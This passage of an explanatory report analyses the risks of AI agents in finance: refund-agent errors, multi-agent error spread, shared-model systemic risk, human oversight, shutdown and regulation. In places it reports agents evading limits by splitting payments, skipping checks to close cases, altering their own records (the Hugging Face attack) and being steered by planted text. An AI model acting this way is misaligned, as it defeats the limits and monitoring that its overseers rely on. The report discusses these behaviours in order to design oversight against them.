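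The cause would be harder to find, too. Knight had seven working servers and a faulty one that ran the same code every time, so a programmer could compare them. If every copy of the refund agent misreads the code, there is no working copy to compare them with. The cause may also be a sentence in the agent's memory rather than a line of code. A firm-wide limit that blocked orders would have stopped Knight's router, but an agent that reaches a limit may try another way to finish its job, such as splitting one payment into two.

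On the other hand, an agent might have helped Knight. It could have read all 97 emails as they arrived, connected them with the recent router change, and alerted an engineer well before 9:30, even if Knight left any shutdown decision to a person.

### Experiments with groups of agents

Kim and colleagues tested how groups of agents handle errors. They ran nine models, with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the strongest, on six sets of tasks. One set covers the work of an entry-level financial analyst, such as studying a merger through news and company filings. They gave single agents and groups the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget.

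| Arrangement | Finance tasks solved | Error amplification, all six sets |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 34.9% | 1.0 |
| Separate agents, with answers joined but not compared | About 55% | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate with each other | 60.9% | 7.8 |
| Agents under a coordinating agent | 63.1% | 4.4 |
| Coordinating agent plus direct messages between agents | 60.4% | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 estimates, from records of the agents' work, how much extra work came from coordination failures, not how many more wrong answers the uncoordinated agents gave. They failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent, and on the finance tasks they failed less often, about 45% of the time compared with 65%. The amplification figure also didn't significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the groups. The ranking is some evidence that coordination limits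 the spread of errors, but neither 17.2 nor 4.4 is a suitable value of *R* for a bank.

Much of the gain on finance tasks came from dividing the work. A single agent had to search one source after another, while a group could split news, filings and business operations among different agents. Separate agents with no coordinator solved about 20 percentage points more of the tasks than a single agent, and adding a coordinator raised the share by about eight more points.

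However, the coordinator did seem to catch some errors. It reduced calculation errors and cut the share of errors in which an agent left out something it needed from between 15.8% and 25.2% to 8.3%. When agents could also message each other directly, calculation errors rose to 26.4%, above the baseline of 20.9% to 24.1%, because rounding errors spread through the added connections between agents.

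Results on other tasks were less encouraging. In a planning game where each step depends on the last, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, against 28.2% for agents under a coordinator and 17.0% for agents working separately. On common business tasks with 16 tools, a coordinator made almost no difference (62.1%, against 62.9% for one agent). Handling a refund is probably closer to these tasks than to researching a merger, since the agent must find the payment before it can look for the shop's refund. Kim and colleagues also estimate that extra agents tend to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, and any agent a bank allows to pay refunds should do at least that well. Splitting each refund among several agents could therefore add messages through which errors spread without improving the decisions.

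The finance tasks also end with an answer to a question, and no agent changed a record that another system then acted on. The experiment therefore covers how errors spread within a single task, but not how they spread from a dispute record to a fraud system.

### When one agent checks another

A bank can keep a single agent deciding each refund and add a second agent to check the decision before the bank pays. If the checker catches 90% of the errors, the 30 wrong refunds an hour fall to three. Kim and colleagues found that having agents check each other's work reduced factual errors by an average of 22.7%, and by 31.4% on the finance tasks, where numbers in a standard layout are easier to verify.

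These figures are well below 90%, and the checker may do even worse when it has the same weakness as the first agent. Suppose it catches 90% of the errors that only the first agent would make, but none of those that both would make. If half of the errors are shared, 16.5 of the 30 wrong refunds get through each hour, and if all are shared, all 30 get through. The fee code is likely to cause shared errors, because a second copy of the same model will tend to read the code the same way and approve the refund.

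However, checking can still help when the same model does both jobs. In the main experiments by Kim and colleagues, the agents in a group used the same type of model, and checking still reduced errors. Many errors are slips, such as overlooking a line in a long record, and the same model can catch these on a second look. A second look works less well when the error comes from how the model understands something.

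There is little evidence that using a different model for the checker would solve this. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed groups on a web research test. With a coordinator, mixed groups scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than groups of only the stronger model. Without a coordinator, they scored 2.0 points higher, mostly because of the stronger model in the mix. But the researchers measured how many tasks each group solved, not how many of one model's errors another caught. A weaker model that does poorly at web research could still notice, for example, that a refund had already arrived.

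A checker that runs on a different model may still repeat the first agent's error. Both can get it wrong if they read the memory note that misinterprets the fee code, or if their instructions leave out the new code. And if the checker reads the first agent's explanation before the payment records, it may accept a plausible account of a failed refund. It should first reach its own decision from the records, then compare that with the first agent's.

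Disagreement between the agents can help reveal errors. In the experiments, contradictions made up a median of 8.1% of the agents' text in failed runs and 2.3% in successful ones. A bank could refer a refund to a person whenever the two agents disagree. But it shouldn't treat agreement as proof that a refund is right, because agents with the same weaknesses tend to make the same mistakes.

Checking can also add work or new errors. If the checker wrongly objects to 2% of the 170 correct decisions an hour, it raises about 34 false objections a day. At 20 minutes each, staff would need about 11 hours a day to review them. Letting the checker overrule the first agent saves that time but turns all 34 into new errors, which other systems then read.

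For the fee code, the best check may be the payment tool itself rather than an agent. If the tool looked for the shop's refund, it would only need to find the £300 credit and wouldn't have to interpret the code. This check would also help against planted text.

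## Escalation between firms: shared models, payments and markets

The new fee code could cause wrong refunds at many banks on the same day. Suppose twenty banks run refund agents on the same foundation model, and all twenty agents misread the code. Each bank loses £90,000 by the evening, and together they lose £1.8 million from this common cause, even if they have no dealings with each other. The misreading may hurt shops more than banks. If one bank blocks payments to the furniture shop, the shop can still sell to other banks' customers, but if all twenty block payments at once, the shop could go out of business.

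Contagion is harm that spreads through a link between firms, such as a loan or a late payment. Banks often use the money they receive during the day to make their own payments. Suppose bank A owes bank B £100 million today, B owes bank C the same amount, and C owes it to A. Each has £20 million in hand. If they all pay what they can as money comes in, they settle all three debts in five rounds. But if the agent managing A's cash misreads a market report and holds back A's payments, B pays C £20 million and runs out of money, then C pays A £40 million and runs out too. A now has all £60 million, while B still owes £80 million and C owes £60 million, although neither made a mistake.

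An £80 million loan to B would let both B and C pay in full. A loan wouldn't help twenty banks read a fee code correctly, but using different models might. The problems can also combine. If the agents at A, B and C all misread the same report, none of them pays, and any bank that could have helped the others keeps its cash.

The argument that agents endanger the whole financial system combines several claims, and the evidence is much better for some than for others. The claims are that firms rely on a few models, that a shared model makes the same errors at many firms, and that agents act in the same markets and payment systems, faster than the people and institutions that normally stabilise those systems.

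### How many firms use the same suppliers

In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% DeepSeek's. The three largest cloud companies served more than 80% of the industry. Two models from different suppliers can therefore fail together if they run in the same data centre.

PYMNTS's *Global Watchdogs Struggle to Track Risks From Advanced AI in Finance* (2026) describes the 76% of respondents as relying on OpenAI, but a firm can use a supplier without relying on it. For example, a bank might draft emails with an OpenAI model and run its refund agent on another company's. The percentages for the four suppliers add up to 183, so respondents used nearly two of them on average, and at least a third used both OpenAI and Google.

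Danielsson and Uthemann expect a few large suppliers to dominate because AI needs computing power, skilled people and data, which are scarce and favour companies that are already large. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, a conference presentation, adds that a few companies, such as Bloomberg, LSEG and S&P, also dominate financial data. A wrong bond price from one of them could mislead agents at many firms, even if those agents ran on different models.

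An outage at a supplier is the simplest common cause of failure, because it stops every agent that depends on that supplier, however differently the firms have set them up. Backup plans can then spread the disruption. Suppose one supplier handles 60% of firms' requests and another handles 40%. If the first goes down and all its customers switch to the second, the second's load rises to two and a half times its usual level. It may slow down or fail, which would also affect firms that never used the first supplier.

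### Whether shared models make shared errors

Two agents can behave differently even if they use the same supplier. Suppliers sell several models and versions, and each bank adds its own instructions, tools and data. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, both from OpenAI, searched very differently in Sierra's tests. One bank's payment tool may also block a wrong refund that another's allows.

Using different suppliers doesn't guarantee different errors either. In the Bank-World tests, models from four suppliers all charged the same fees twice, but only two of the four made mistakes when dividing the partners' cash. Changing suppliers could therefore have helped with the cash but probably not with the fees. In both tasks the agents had the same instructions, so the results don't show how often agents set up by different banks would fail together.

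In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board warns that sharing models, data or infrastructure can lead firms to behave alike, which could worsen market stress. If a supplier changes its model without adequate notice, many firms could end up with the same fault on the same day, and each might assume the problem was its own. Reed and colleagues point out that companies in the AI supply chain may withhold what they know about risks for commercial reasons, which would make the shared fault harder to recognise.

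Sharing a model makes incidents rarer but larger. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of misreading any new code. If twenty banks' agents err independently, the chance that at least one bank has a problem is about 18%, but the chance that all twenty do is practically zero. If they share both the model and its errors, there is a 1% chance that all twenty have the problem and a 99% chance that none does. The expected number of affected banks is 0.2 in both cases. Once someone notices a fault in a shared model, the supplier may be able to correct it for every bank at once.

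### A shared risk that more banks cannot dilute

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary monograph, analyzes what happens to losses when many agents share a model. Both authors work in the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity.

One of their central results assumes that a shared failure either happens or doesn't, with probability *p*, and costs the average agent *M* when it does. Each agent also has ordinary losses that are independent of everyone else's and average μ. As the number of agents grows, the average loss per agent over the worst periods approaches

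*M* × *p*/(1 − τ) + μ.

Here 1 − τ is the share of periods that count as the worst, and *p* must be no larger than that share. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula, so adding agents cannot reduce the loss.

In a hypothetical example applying this to refunds, each bank's refund operation is one agent. The shared failure costs each bank £90,000 and happens on one working day in 250, so *p* is 0.004. Ordinary losses average £10,000 a day. The average loss per bank is £90,000 × 0.004/0.01 + £10,000 = £46,000 over the worst 1% of days, but only £10,360 over all days.

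If each bank instead had an independent one-in-250 chance of losing £90,000, about four of the thousand banks would lose that amount on a typical day. The average loss per bank would stay close to £10,360 every day. With the shared failure, the average is £10,000 on 249 days out of 250 and £100,000 on the remaining day. A single bank's accounts would look much the same in either case, so no bank could discover the shared risk from its own losses.

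Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators need to limit shared dependence on any single foundation model before problems occur. For irreversible harm, they calculate that the extra risk is proportional to *g*(1 − *c*), where *g* is the share of agents exposed to the shared failure and *c* is the share of the extra harm that prevention stops. Halving the number of exposed banks therefore cuts this risk as much as a payment tool that blocks half of the extra harm.

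However, this calculation assumes that agents outside the exposed group have no shared failure of their own. The table below shows what happens if the banks divide evenly among several models, each with its own one-in-250 chance of failing.

| Models in use | Days a year with a shared failure | Average loss per bank on such a day | Average loss per bank over the worst 1% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
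| One | 1 | £100,000 | £46,000 |
| Two | About 2 | £55,000 | £46,000 |
| Ten | About 10 | £19,000 | About £19,600 |

Moving half of the banks to a second model makes failures half as large but twice as frequent, so the average loss over the worst 1% of days doesn't change. The move may still be worthwhile, because the banking system can absorb two moderate losses more easily than one large one. But the benefit is smaller than the formula with *g* implies until the banks use many models.

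Nagaraj and Lee also conclude that monitoring and later detection cannot remove the shared risk, because they assume that detection comes after the irreversible action. That assumption fits a single large payment that nobody can recover, but fits the refund agent less well. If an alarm stops the fee code error after an hour, *M* falls from £90,000 to £9,000, and the average over the worst days falls to £13,600.

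The numbers in the monograph are illustrative too, and Nagaraj and Lee say the central open problem is matching the model to real data. Their result shows what a shared failure would do, but not whether banks' agents have one or how often it would happen.

A bank has little reason to reduce this risk on its own. If it leaves the most popular model, its new model can fail just as badly, and the switch mainly makes those failures less likely to coincide with failures at other firms. That mostly benefits others, while the bank pays for the switch and may get a worse model. This could help explain why 43% of regulators in the Cambridge survey were concerned about concentration, compared with 28% of the industry.

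### Whether agents control enough money

A shared error can threaten the financial system only if it affects enough money or enough essential services. The £1.8 million that twenty banks lose on refunds would be negligible across a banking system. An agent that controls a bank's cash, like the one at bank A, could do far more harm, but there is little public evidence that banks give agents that much authority.

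In June, the FSB found little evidence that firms use generative AI for fully autonomous trading. For now, this is the best reason to doubt that language-model agents could cause a market crash by themselves. The finding may still hold, since neither CNA nor PYMNTS reports a change to it in the final version, but CNA reports that the FSB strengthened its recommendations on agents partly because of growing interest from firms.

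But agents can influence trades without placing them. The June draft describes research agents at banks and brokers that compare hedging strategies for human traders. If agents at ten banks recommend selling the same bond and the banks' traders approve, the market receives the same orders as it would from ten autonomous agents, only more slowly. Human approval would reduce the risk only if some traders disagreed with the recommendation.

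### Speed and the decision to sell

Danielsson describes the start of a financial crisis as a moment when each firm chooses either to run, by selling assets or withdrawing funding before others do, or to stay, by keeping its assets or buying more. If most firms stay, the shock may pass, but if most run, those that act last get the worst prices and may go bankrupt.

Suppose a bank holds £1 billion in bonds when bad news arrives. The table gives its loss in each case.

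| The bank's choice | Other firms hold | Other firms sell |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | £0 | £100 million |
| Sell at once | £20 million | £40 million |

The bank does best by selling if it believes the others are more than 25% likely to sell. Every firm can reason the same way, so all may sell and lose £40 million each, even though they would lose nothing if they all held.

A shared model affects this choice even if no agent copies another. If the bank's agent recommends selling, and the bank knows that its competitors use the same model with similar instructions, the recommendation suggests that their agents are recommending the same thing. This could raise the bank's estimate of the chance of a sell-off above 25% and make selling the right choice. A recommendation to hold would be reassuring for the same reason. Danielsson accordingly expects AI to stabilise markets when it stays in the market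 and to amplify a crisis when it pulls out.

Firms that use different models can also join the same run if they give those models the same objective. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that self-preservation in times of stress is part of every financial crisis. They expect AI systems that interact to face much the same problems as people, including runs that start because everyone fears being last. An instruction to "keep the bank safe" could therefore lead agents built on different models to sell at the same time. Danielsson also concludes that AI has the least to learn from about crises, which is when firms need it most. A typical developed country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43.

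In Danielsson's judgement, if agents do run, a crisis that once took days or weeks would take minutes or hours. The stock market crash of October 1987, to which automated selling contributed, is a partial precedent. Speed can also help stabilise a market. An agent that buys when prices fall too far can act as quickly as one that sells, and an agent at a lender could notice bank B's shortage and offer it a loan within minutes. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that, once people have set the right objectives, AI might react to a crisis better than a person would, but they still fear that AI will do more to destabilise the system than to protect it.

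### Whether language models follow the herd

Traders herd when they follow others instead of relying on their own information. *Taming the Animal Spirits*, a 2025 Federal Reserve paper, tested language models in trading experiments like those used to study herding among people. The models herded less than people did, which is evidence against the idea that agents will make markets more prone to bubbles and panics by copying one another.

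However, agents can make the same trade without copying each other. If ten agents independently misread an announcement in the same way, all ten may sell. A simple laboratory market is also very different from a crisis, in which a firm may have to sell to survive.

Nagaraj and Lee's model separates the effect of copying from that of a shared failure. In an extended version, each agent's own loss grows by a fraction λ of the other agents' average loss, which multiplies the average loss by 1/(1 − λ). In the refund example, a λ of 0.5 would double the £46,000 to £92,000. If language models copy less than people, λ is lower and they amplify a shared failure less, but even a λ of zero would leave the original £46,000 loss.

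When there are many agents and no shared failure, a constant amount of copying raises the average loss but adds almost no risk of an unusually bad day. That risk grows if agents copy each other more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee show that losses then rise together even if the agents share no model. An experiment under calm conditions could miss this effect.

Danielsson argues that people stabilise markets because they are more varied than AI systems. This is compatible with the Federal Reserve's result, because people could differ more than agents in their first reactions and still copy each other more afterwards. Whether a market of agents is safer than a market of people depends on which effect is larger, which probably varies with how many different models the agents use.

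### Stopping a run before it starts

Exchanges can suspend trading when prices fall too fast, but Danielsson warns that firms may not be able to switch off AI systems they need in order to operate. He suggests that central banks set up lending or buying facilities that start automatically under published conditions. Central banks usually prefer to decide case by case, which may take too long if a crisis develops in minutes.

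In the bond example, suppose the central bank promises to buy at a price that limits any loss to £30 million. If other firms sell, the bank now loses at most £30 million whether it holds or sells. If they don't, the bank loses nothing by holding and £20 million by selling. The bank therefore no longer has a reason to rush to sell. However, firms may buy riskier bonds if they expect the central bank to limit their losses. Danielsson acknowledges that firms could exploit a badly designed facility.

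Supervisors also need to know which firms share a model. Only 24% of financial authorities collect data on firms' use of AI, and 43% have no plans to start within two years, according to PYMNTS's report on the Cambridge survey. Danielsson suggests reports on which models firms use, where the models run and for what purposes, along with major updates and incidents. These reports would help supervisors estimate *g* for a particular job, such as managing cash, which they cannot do from the 76% figure.

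Supervisors could have the same blind spots as the firms they oversee. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that an authority that analyses the financial system with the same AI as those firms may recognise a weakness only after a crisis has begun. They recommend that authorities use systems from several suppliers, trained on different data.

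## Human oversight, limits on authority and responsibility

A bank can restrict what its agents can do, check their work before or after it takes effect, and stop them when something goes wrong. The table shows which of the four kinds of risk each safeguard mainly reduces.

| Safeguard | Risks it mainly reduces | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | All four | Harm the agent can do with the permissions it needs |
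| Payment limits | Operational, alignment | Many small wrong payments, and any misuse of data |
| Human approval | Operational, alignment | Errors that look right to a hurried reviewer |
| Monitoring of steps | Data-privacy, alignment, escalation | Normal-looking steps based on a misreading |
| Logs | None directly, but they help staff find the cause | Everything, until someone reads them |
| Reversal | Operational, escalation | Disclosed data, and money that has left the bank |
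| Shutdown | Escalation, and further harm of any kind | Harm already done, and harm from the shutdown itself |

### Permissions and payment limits

*Frontier and agentic AI*, a discussion paper from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, distinguishes an agent's capability, its access and the authority the firm intends it to have. A more capable model can do more with the same access, so a bank should review an agent's permissions when it upgrades the model as well as when it adds a tool.

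The Financial Stability Board's June draft recommends "least privilege", which means giving an agent, and any agents it passes work to, only the permissions the task requires. It also describes access systems that grant and withdraw permissions in real time. With such a system, the refund agent could open a customer's account only while her dispute was open. Each copy works on one case at a time, so an attacker who hijacked a copy would reach one account instead of every account. The draft also advises firms to give each agent its own identifier. If several agents share a login, the bank can't easily tell which one acted, or cut one off without stopping the others.

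Payment limits work best against large, fast losses. Suppose the bank with the refund agent adds a daily cap of £700,000, a little above the £600,000 it normally pays out. An agent that paid £5,000 on every case would spend £1 million an hour and reach the cap in 42 minutes, so the bank would lose at most £700,000 instead of £10 million. The cap would not catch the misread fee code, which adds £90,000 a day and brings the total to only £690,000. A cap low enough to catch it would also stop the agent on busy days.

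The draft suggests having one or two people approve large transactions. It also suggests keeping agents out of payment systems, so that a person carries out each payment. According to CNA, the FSB tells firms in the final guidance to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. Amount shouldn't be the only trigger, because fraudsters can keep their claims small and some harmful actions involve no payment. Firms could also require the refund agent to get approval before it sends money to a new account, closes a customer's account, or saves a note that other copies of the agent will read.

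### The FSB's six forms of oversight

Sound Practice 10 in the Financial Stability Board's draft asks for human oversight that suits the importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use of AI. The people who provide it need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The draft lists six common forms:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person approves every decision. The draft suggests this where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim.
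- **Human-on-the-loop:** the AI acts alone, and a person steps in periodically or when necessary, for example when a chatbot's customer seems frustrated.
- **AI-in-the-loop:** AI helps to monitor performance and alerts people, who stay in control.
- **Human-in-command:** people decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its limits, without approving each decision.
- **Kill switch:** people can halt the AI or restrict it in stages.
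- **Contestability:** people affected by a decision can appeal against it.

The Asian Banker reports that the draft favours human-in-command for agents because reviewing each decision doesn't scale. The bank whose analysts approve every new fraud rule is only a partial exception, since each approval covers many payments. Similarly, when an employee approves the refund agent's note about a new fee code, that approval settles 30 cases an hour.

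Letting customers contest an agent's decisions corrects only some errors. A customer who doesn't receive £300 she is owed may well appeal, but one who receives it twice probably won't. Customers also can't appeal against a privacy failure they don't know about.

Shankar S, who responded to the draft as an individual, objects that Sound Practice 10 does not address whether the oversight is independent of the system it oversees. In several of the draft's examples, people intervene only when the AI reports low confidence or when software detects that a customer is frustrated. This is a serious weakness because an agent that confidently misreads a fee code will never report low confidence, and a customer who has received an extra £300 won't sound frustrated. Ordinary software that the agent can't influence should therefore trigger at least some interventions by comparing the amount, the destination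 account and the shop's refunds with the bank's records. Reviewing a random sample also requires no signal from the agent.

The draft's abandoned advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees" meant adapting human resources controls and processes to them. Some of these controls suit agents, such as a named manager, a written job description, a trial period with low limits, and an exit procedure that removes access. Others depend on facts about people. An employee who passed training last month is still the same person today, but a supplier's update can put a different model behind the same identifier overnight. Banks also split sensitive tasks between two employees so that neither can steal alone. Two copies of one agent don't provide the same protection, because the same planted text can steer both.

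### Whether human approval is enough

Suppose a person must approve every refund before the bank pays it. At six minutes each, reviewing 2,000 cases a day takes 200 hours, or about 29 people working seven hours each. Reviewing 10% of them takes 20 hours, or about three people.

A person needs 20 minutes to settle a dispute from scratch, so a reviewer with six minutes has to rely on the agent's summary for much of the case. If the summary wrongly states that the shop made no refund, the reviewer will catch the error only by checking the shop's transactions. If reviewers instead decided all 2,000 cases from scratch, the bank would need about 95 people on seven-hour shifts, and the agent would save it no labour.

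Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer, makes such a review less reliable. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the right rating about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Reviewing refunds is a different task, but people with less training and a long queue are probably prone to the same bias.

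Refund reviewers also see few errors. If 68 of the 2,000 cases are faulty, a reviewer who handles 70 cases a day will see two or three faulty ones. She could approve every case without looking and still be right about 97% of the time. The table assumes that reviewers catch half of the faulty cases they see, and that 61 of the 68 faulty cases are among the 200 hardest disputes, as in the earlier example.

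| Cases reviewed | Hours a day | People | Faulty cases caught | Faulty cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 200 | 29 | 34 | 34 |
| A random 200 | 20 | 3 | 3 or 4 | 64 or 65 |
| The 200 hardest | 20 | 3 | About 30 | About 38 |

Three people who review the hardest disputes catch nearly as many errors as 29 people who review everything, but only if the bank can identify the hard disputes and the errors are honest mistakes. An agent that skips the shop lookup does so on small claims, which look easy, and a fraudster will try to make a claim look ordinary. The bank therefore also needs to review a random sample of disputes.

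In its draft, the Financial Stability Board tells firms to check whether their reviewers are effective and to investigate "rubber-stamping", where people consistently approve an agent's recommendations. A 100% approval rate could mean that the reviewers are careless or that the agent is very good. To find out which, a bank could put one faulty test case into each reviewer's queue every day and block its payment even if the reviewer approves it. A bank with 29 reviewers would have 290 results after ten working days, enough to estimate the share of errors they catch to within about six percentage points.

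The draft also suggests rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions. A reviewer judged only on cases per hour has much the same incentive as the agent that skipped lookups.

Human approval is not enough on its own for an agent that makes thousands of small decisions. It makes much more sense for rare, large ones, because the staff time it takes depends on the number of decisions, not their size. If a bank's agent proposes one £100 million transfer a day, two people can easily spend an hour checking it.

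Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, also argue that agents need more than a person in the loop. They studied oversight in scientific settings and describe three practices: auditing finished work, monitoring work in progress, and steering the agent while it works. A bank would have little time to steer an agent during a refund case, which lasts about six minutes, but it could audit and monitor the agent's work.

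### Monitoring, logs and reversal

The refund agent takes 80,000 steps a day. If people spent five seconds on each, monitoring would take 111 hours a day, the work of 16 people. The Asian Banker notes that the FSB, in its draft, expects real-time monitoring by people to become less practical as firms use more agents, and that another AI agent may sometimes have to help.

Simple counts can handle some of the monitoring without a second agent. Under the draft, firms should look for agents that query databases they don't need or open more customer records than their task requires. Software could count how many customers' accounts the refund agent accesses in each case, which should normally be one. A rise would suggest a privacy problem. Software could also track the share of small claims that the agent pays without checking the shop's refunds. A rise in that share would suggest an alignment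 problem.

An alert is useful only if someone acts on it, and Knight Capital's staff generally didn't read theirs. The refund bank's software could instead pause new payments when a count passes a limit, until a person decides whether to resume.

The draft also suggests recording the agent's reasoning at each decision point, the tools it used, and the outcome, including what the agent counted as success. This last item could be particularly helpful in finding alignment problems, because an agent that records "case closed" may be pursuing a different goal from one that records "customer correctly refunded". But the agent may describe its own work wrongly, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face researched ways to alter their records. Software outside the agent should therefore write the log of tool calls and store it where the agent can't change it.

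In its response to the draft, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company proposes that firms measure how long it takes to detect, contain, reverse or reconcile wrong actions. If an alarm detects the fee code error after an hour and staff take ten minutes to stop the agent, the agent will have approved 35 wrong refunds totalling £10,500. Recovering that money from customers could take weeks.

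The bank could avoid most of this by holding each refund, and each letter, for two hours before sending it. It could then cancel all 35 refunds before any money left, and few customers would mind the wait. Staff would still have to correct the 35 dispute records and check up to 105 entries in other systems. At two minutes each, checking those entries would take up to three and a half hours. For payments that must arrive at once, a delay could do more harm than the errors it prevents.

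### Switching an agent off

Danielsson's warning about AI systems that firms cannot operate without is the main objection to relying on a kill switch. Suppose the agent at bank A has taken over all cash management, and the staff who used to do the job have left. If the agent starts wrongly holding back payments, switching it off stops the errors but leaves nobody to decide which payments to make.

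A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note, describes a similar problem in cyberattacks. A firm may have to cancel an automated service's login or take systems offline to contain an attack. This can disrupt an important service for longer than the firm's "impact tolerance", the most disruption it has decided it can accept. Exceeding that tolerance can itself have regulatory consequences.

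One reply is that a firm can practise shutdowns. Stephen T, another individual who responded to the draft, proposes three requirements for important or high-risk agents. The firm would set a target for how long full deactivation takes after the decision to shut an agent down. It would cancel all of the agent's credentials, open sessions and tool access, along with any credentials the agent had passed to other agents. It would also hold regular exercises, like those for disaster recovery. The second requirement is easy to overlook, but if the refund bank stops the model and leaves the agent's payment login active, retry software could keep sending refunds.

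The bank should run the exercise while cases are open, so that it learns how to finish or cancel them. The DFSA paper treats completing unfinished work and reconciling its outcomes as part of recovery.

The bank also needs people who can take over when the agent is shut down. Handling all 2,000 of a day's disputes would take 95 trained employees, which is too many to keep idle, but not every dispute is urgent. If 200 customers can't wait, ten people can handle their disputes at 20 minutes each. The other disputes would build up to 5,400 over a three-day shutdown. Once the agent was safe to restart, the bank could clear them in about three days by running twice as many copies. The staff also need regular practice, and the daily audit of 100 random cases would provide it for about five of them while also checking the agent.

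This largely answers the objection for refunds, because most customers can wait a few days. It is less convincing for cash management during a panic, when an hour's delay can leave other banks short of money. The bank would need staff who could take over within minutes, using tools that don't depend on the agent. If the bank can't show in an exercise that they can do this, it shouldn't give an agent full control of the job.

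### Who answers for an agent's act

An agent owns nothing and has no legal standing, so a court can't fine it or order it to compensate a customer, and responsibility falls first on the firm. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) holds a firm and its senior managers responsible for compliance whether they built the agent or bought it, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. If the refund agent wrongly refuses a customer's claim, the bank can't tell her to seek the money from its supplier.

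The UK's senior managers regime can also hold individuals responsible. Firms identify who is responsible for each main area of the business, and the regulator can penalise that person for a breach in their area if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The FCA can fine people or ban them from regulated work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that, for AI, reasonable steps include understanding the risks, providing effective oversight, and having suitable controls and ways to raise problems.

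The manager is not automatically liable for every wrong refund. The head of disputes would probably have a good defence if she had tested the agent, limited its permissions and stopped the fee code error within an hour. Her defence would be much weaker if she had chosen the agent's score, never looked at an audit, and couldn't say who was able to switch the agent off.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent's work crosses departments. One manager may run disputes, another the payment tool and a third the fraud system that reads the agent's records. If nobody is responsible for the connections between them, each manager can reasonably claim that her part worked. The bank should name one owner who has the authority to stop the agent, and someone who must approve each new system that reads its output.

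The employee who approves a refund is also easy to blame if the refund was a mistake. An employee who had six minutes and no access to the shop's transactions couldn't reasonably have found the error, so whoever designed the review should be responsible.

Whether the supplier reimburses the bank for a loss depends mostly on the contract between them. For example, if an unannounced model change causes £90,000 of wrong refunds, but the contract limits the supplier's liability to £20,000, the bank bears at least £70,000. The Financial Stability Board's draft recommends contracts that cover business continuity and termination, and give firms rights to information, access and audits. These rights help a bank find out what changed, but a small bank may struggle to get them from a very large supplier.

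A supplier may also need its own authorisation if its agent does regulated work, such as giving financial advice or providing payment services. According to The Paypers, the FCA has made clear that calling a business a technology provider doesn't remove this requirement.

### Supervisors' rules and questions

The UK is applying its existing rules to agents. The Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned and published in July 2026, found those rules fit for purpose. Travers Smith's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the review qualified this finding. Existing governance rules work well where a person stays in control as operator, collaborator or decision-maker, but governing AI gets harder once people only approve what it does, which is close to the role of the reviewer of refunds.

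Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi told a parliamentary committee on 13 October that the regulator was not yet asking for new powers over AI. The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. In November, Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued that delegating to an agent whose aims may differ from one's own is an old problem. He asked for good governance, transparency and accountability, but not new regulations.

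The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 24 November and set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have and that they can control the risks in real time and under stress. They also have to prepare for customers who use their own agents. If a customer's agent disputes a payment, for example, the bank needs to know what the customer has allowed it to do.

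On 26 October, the Bank of England and the FCA published results from their fourth AI survey. Legal 500 reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. The results cover only the firms that took part, but they suggest that most UK firms with agents still keep people in charge of the final action.

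The survey also found that firms more often had controls on data risk before deployment than monitoring and review afterwards. For outside suppliers' systems that they considered highly important, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and contracts. Neither would help a bank notice a fault on the day it began, such as an updated model misreading fee codes.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or prices their life or health insurance as high-risk and requires human oversight of it. The EU has postponed these requirements until 2 December 2027. An agent that decides on loans could count as high-risk, but one that only handles refunds probably would not. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and covers financial firms' technology in general, including agents. It requires firms to test their systems, report major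 incidents and plan how they would leave an important supplier. It also lets EU authorities oversee the most critical suppliers directly.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. Under the proposed guidelines, which explicitly cover agents, firms should match their controls to the risk of each use.

FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority their users intended. It suggested that firms track agents' actions and restrict what they can do. The report creates no new duties, but brokers' existing duties can apply to agents. For example, the market access rule that the SEC enforced against Knight Capital concerns the orders a broker sends, so it would matter little whether an old router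 or an AI agent sent them.

### The argument over rules for agents

FSB (2026) lists respondents including banking and insurance associations, technology companies and individuals. GFMA (2026), the response of a global association of financial firms, asks the FSB to keep its guidance principles-based and technology-neutral, and to keep it from becoming prescriptive. JPMorganChase wrote that it was strongly aligned with the FSB's approach, which treats the practices as options to choose from rather than a standard.

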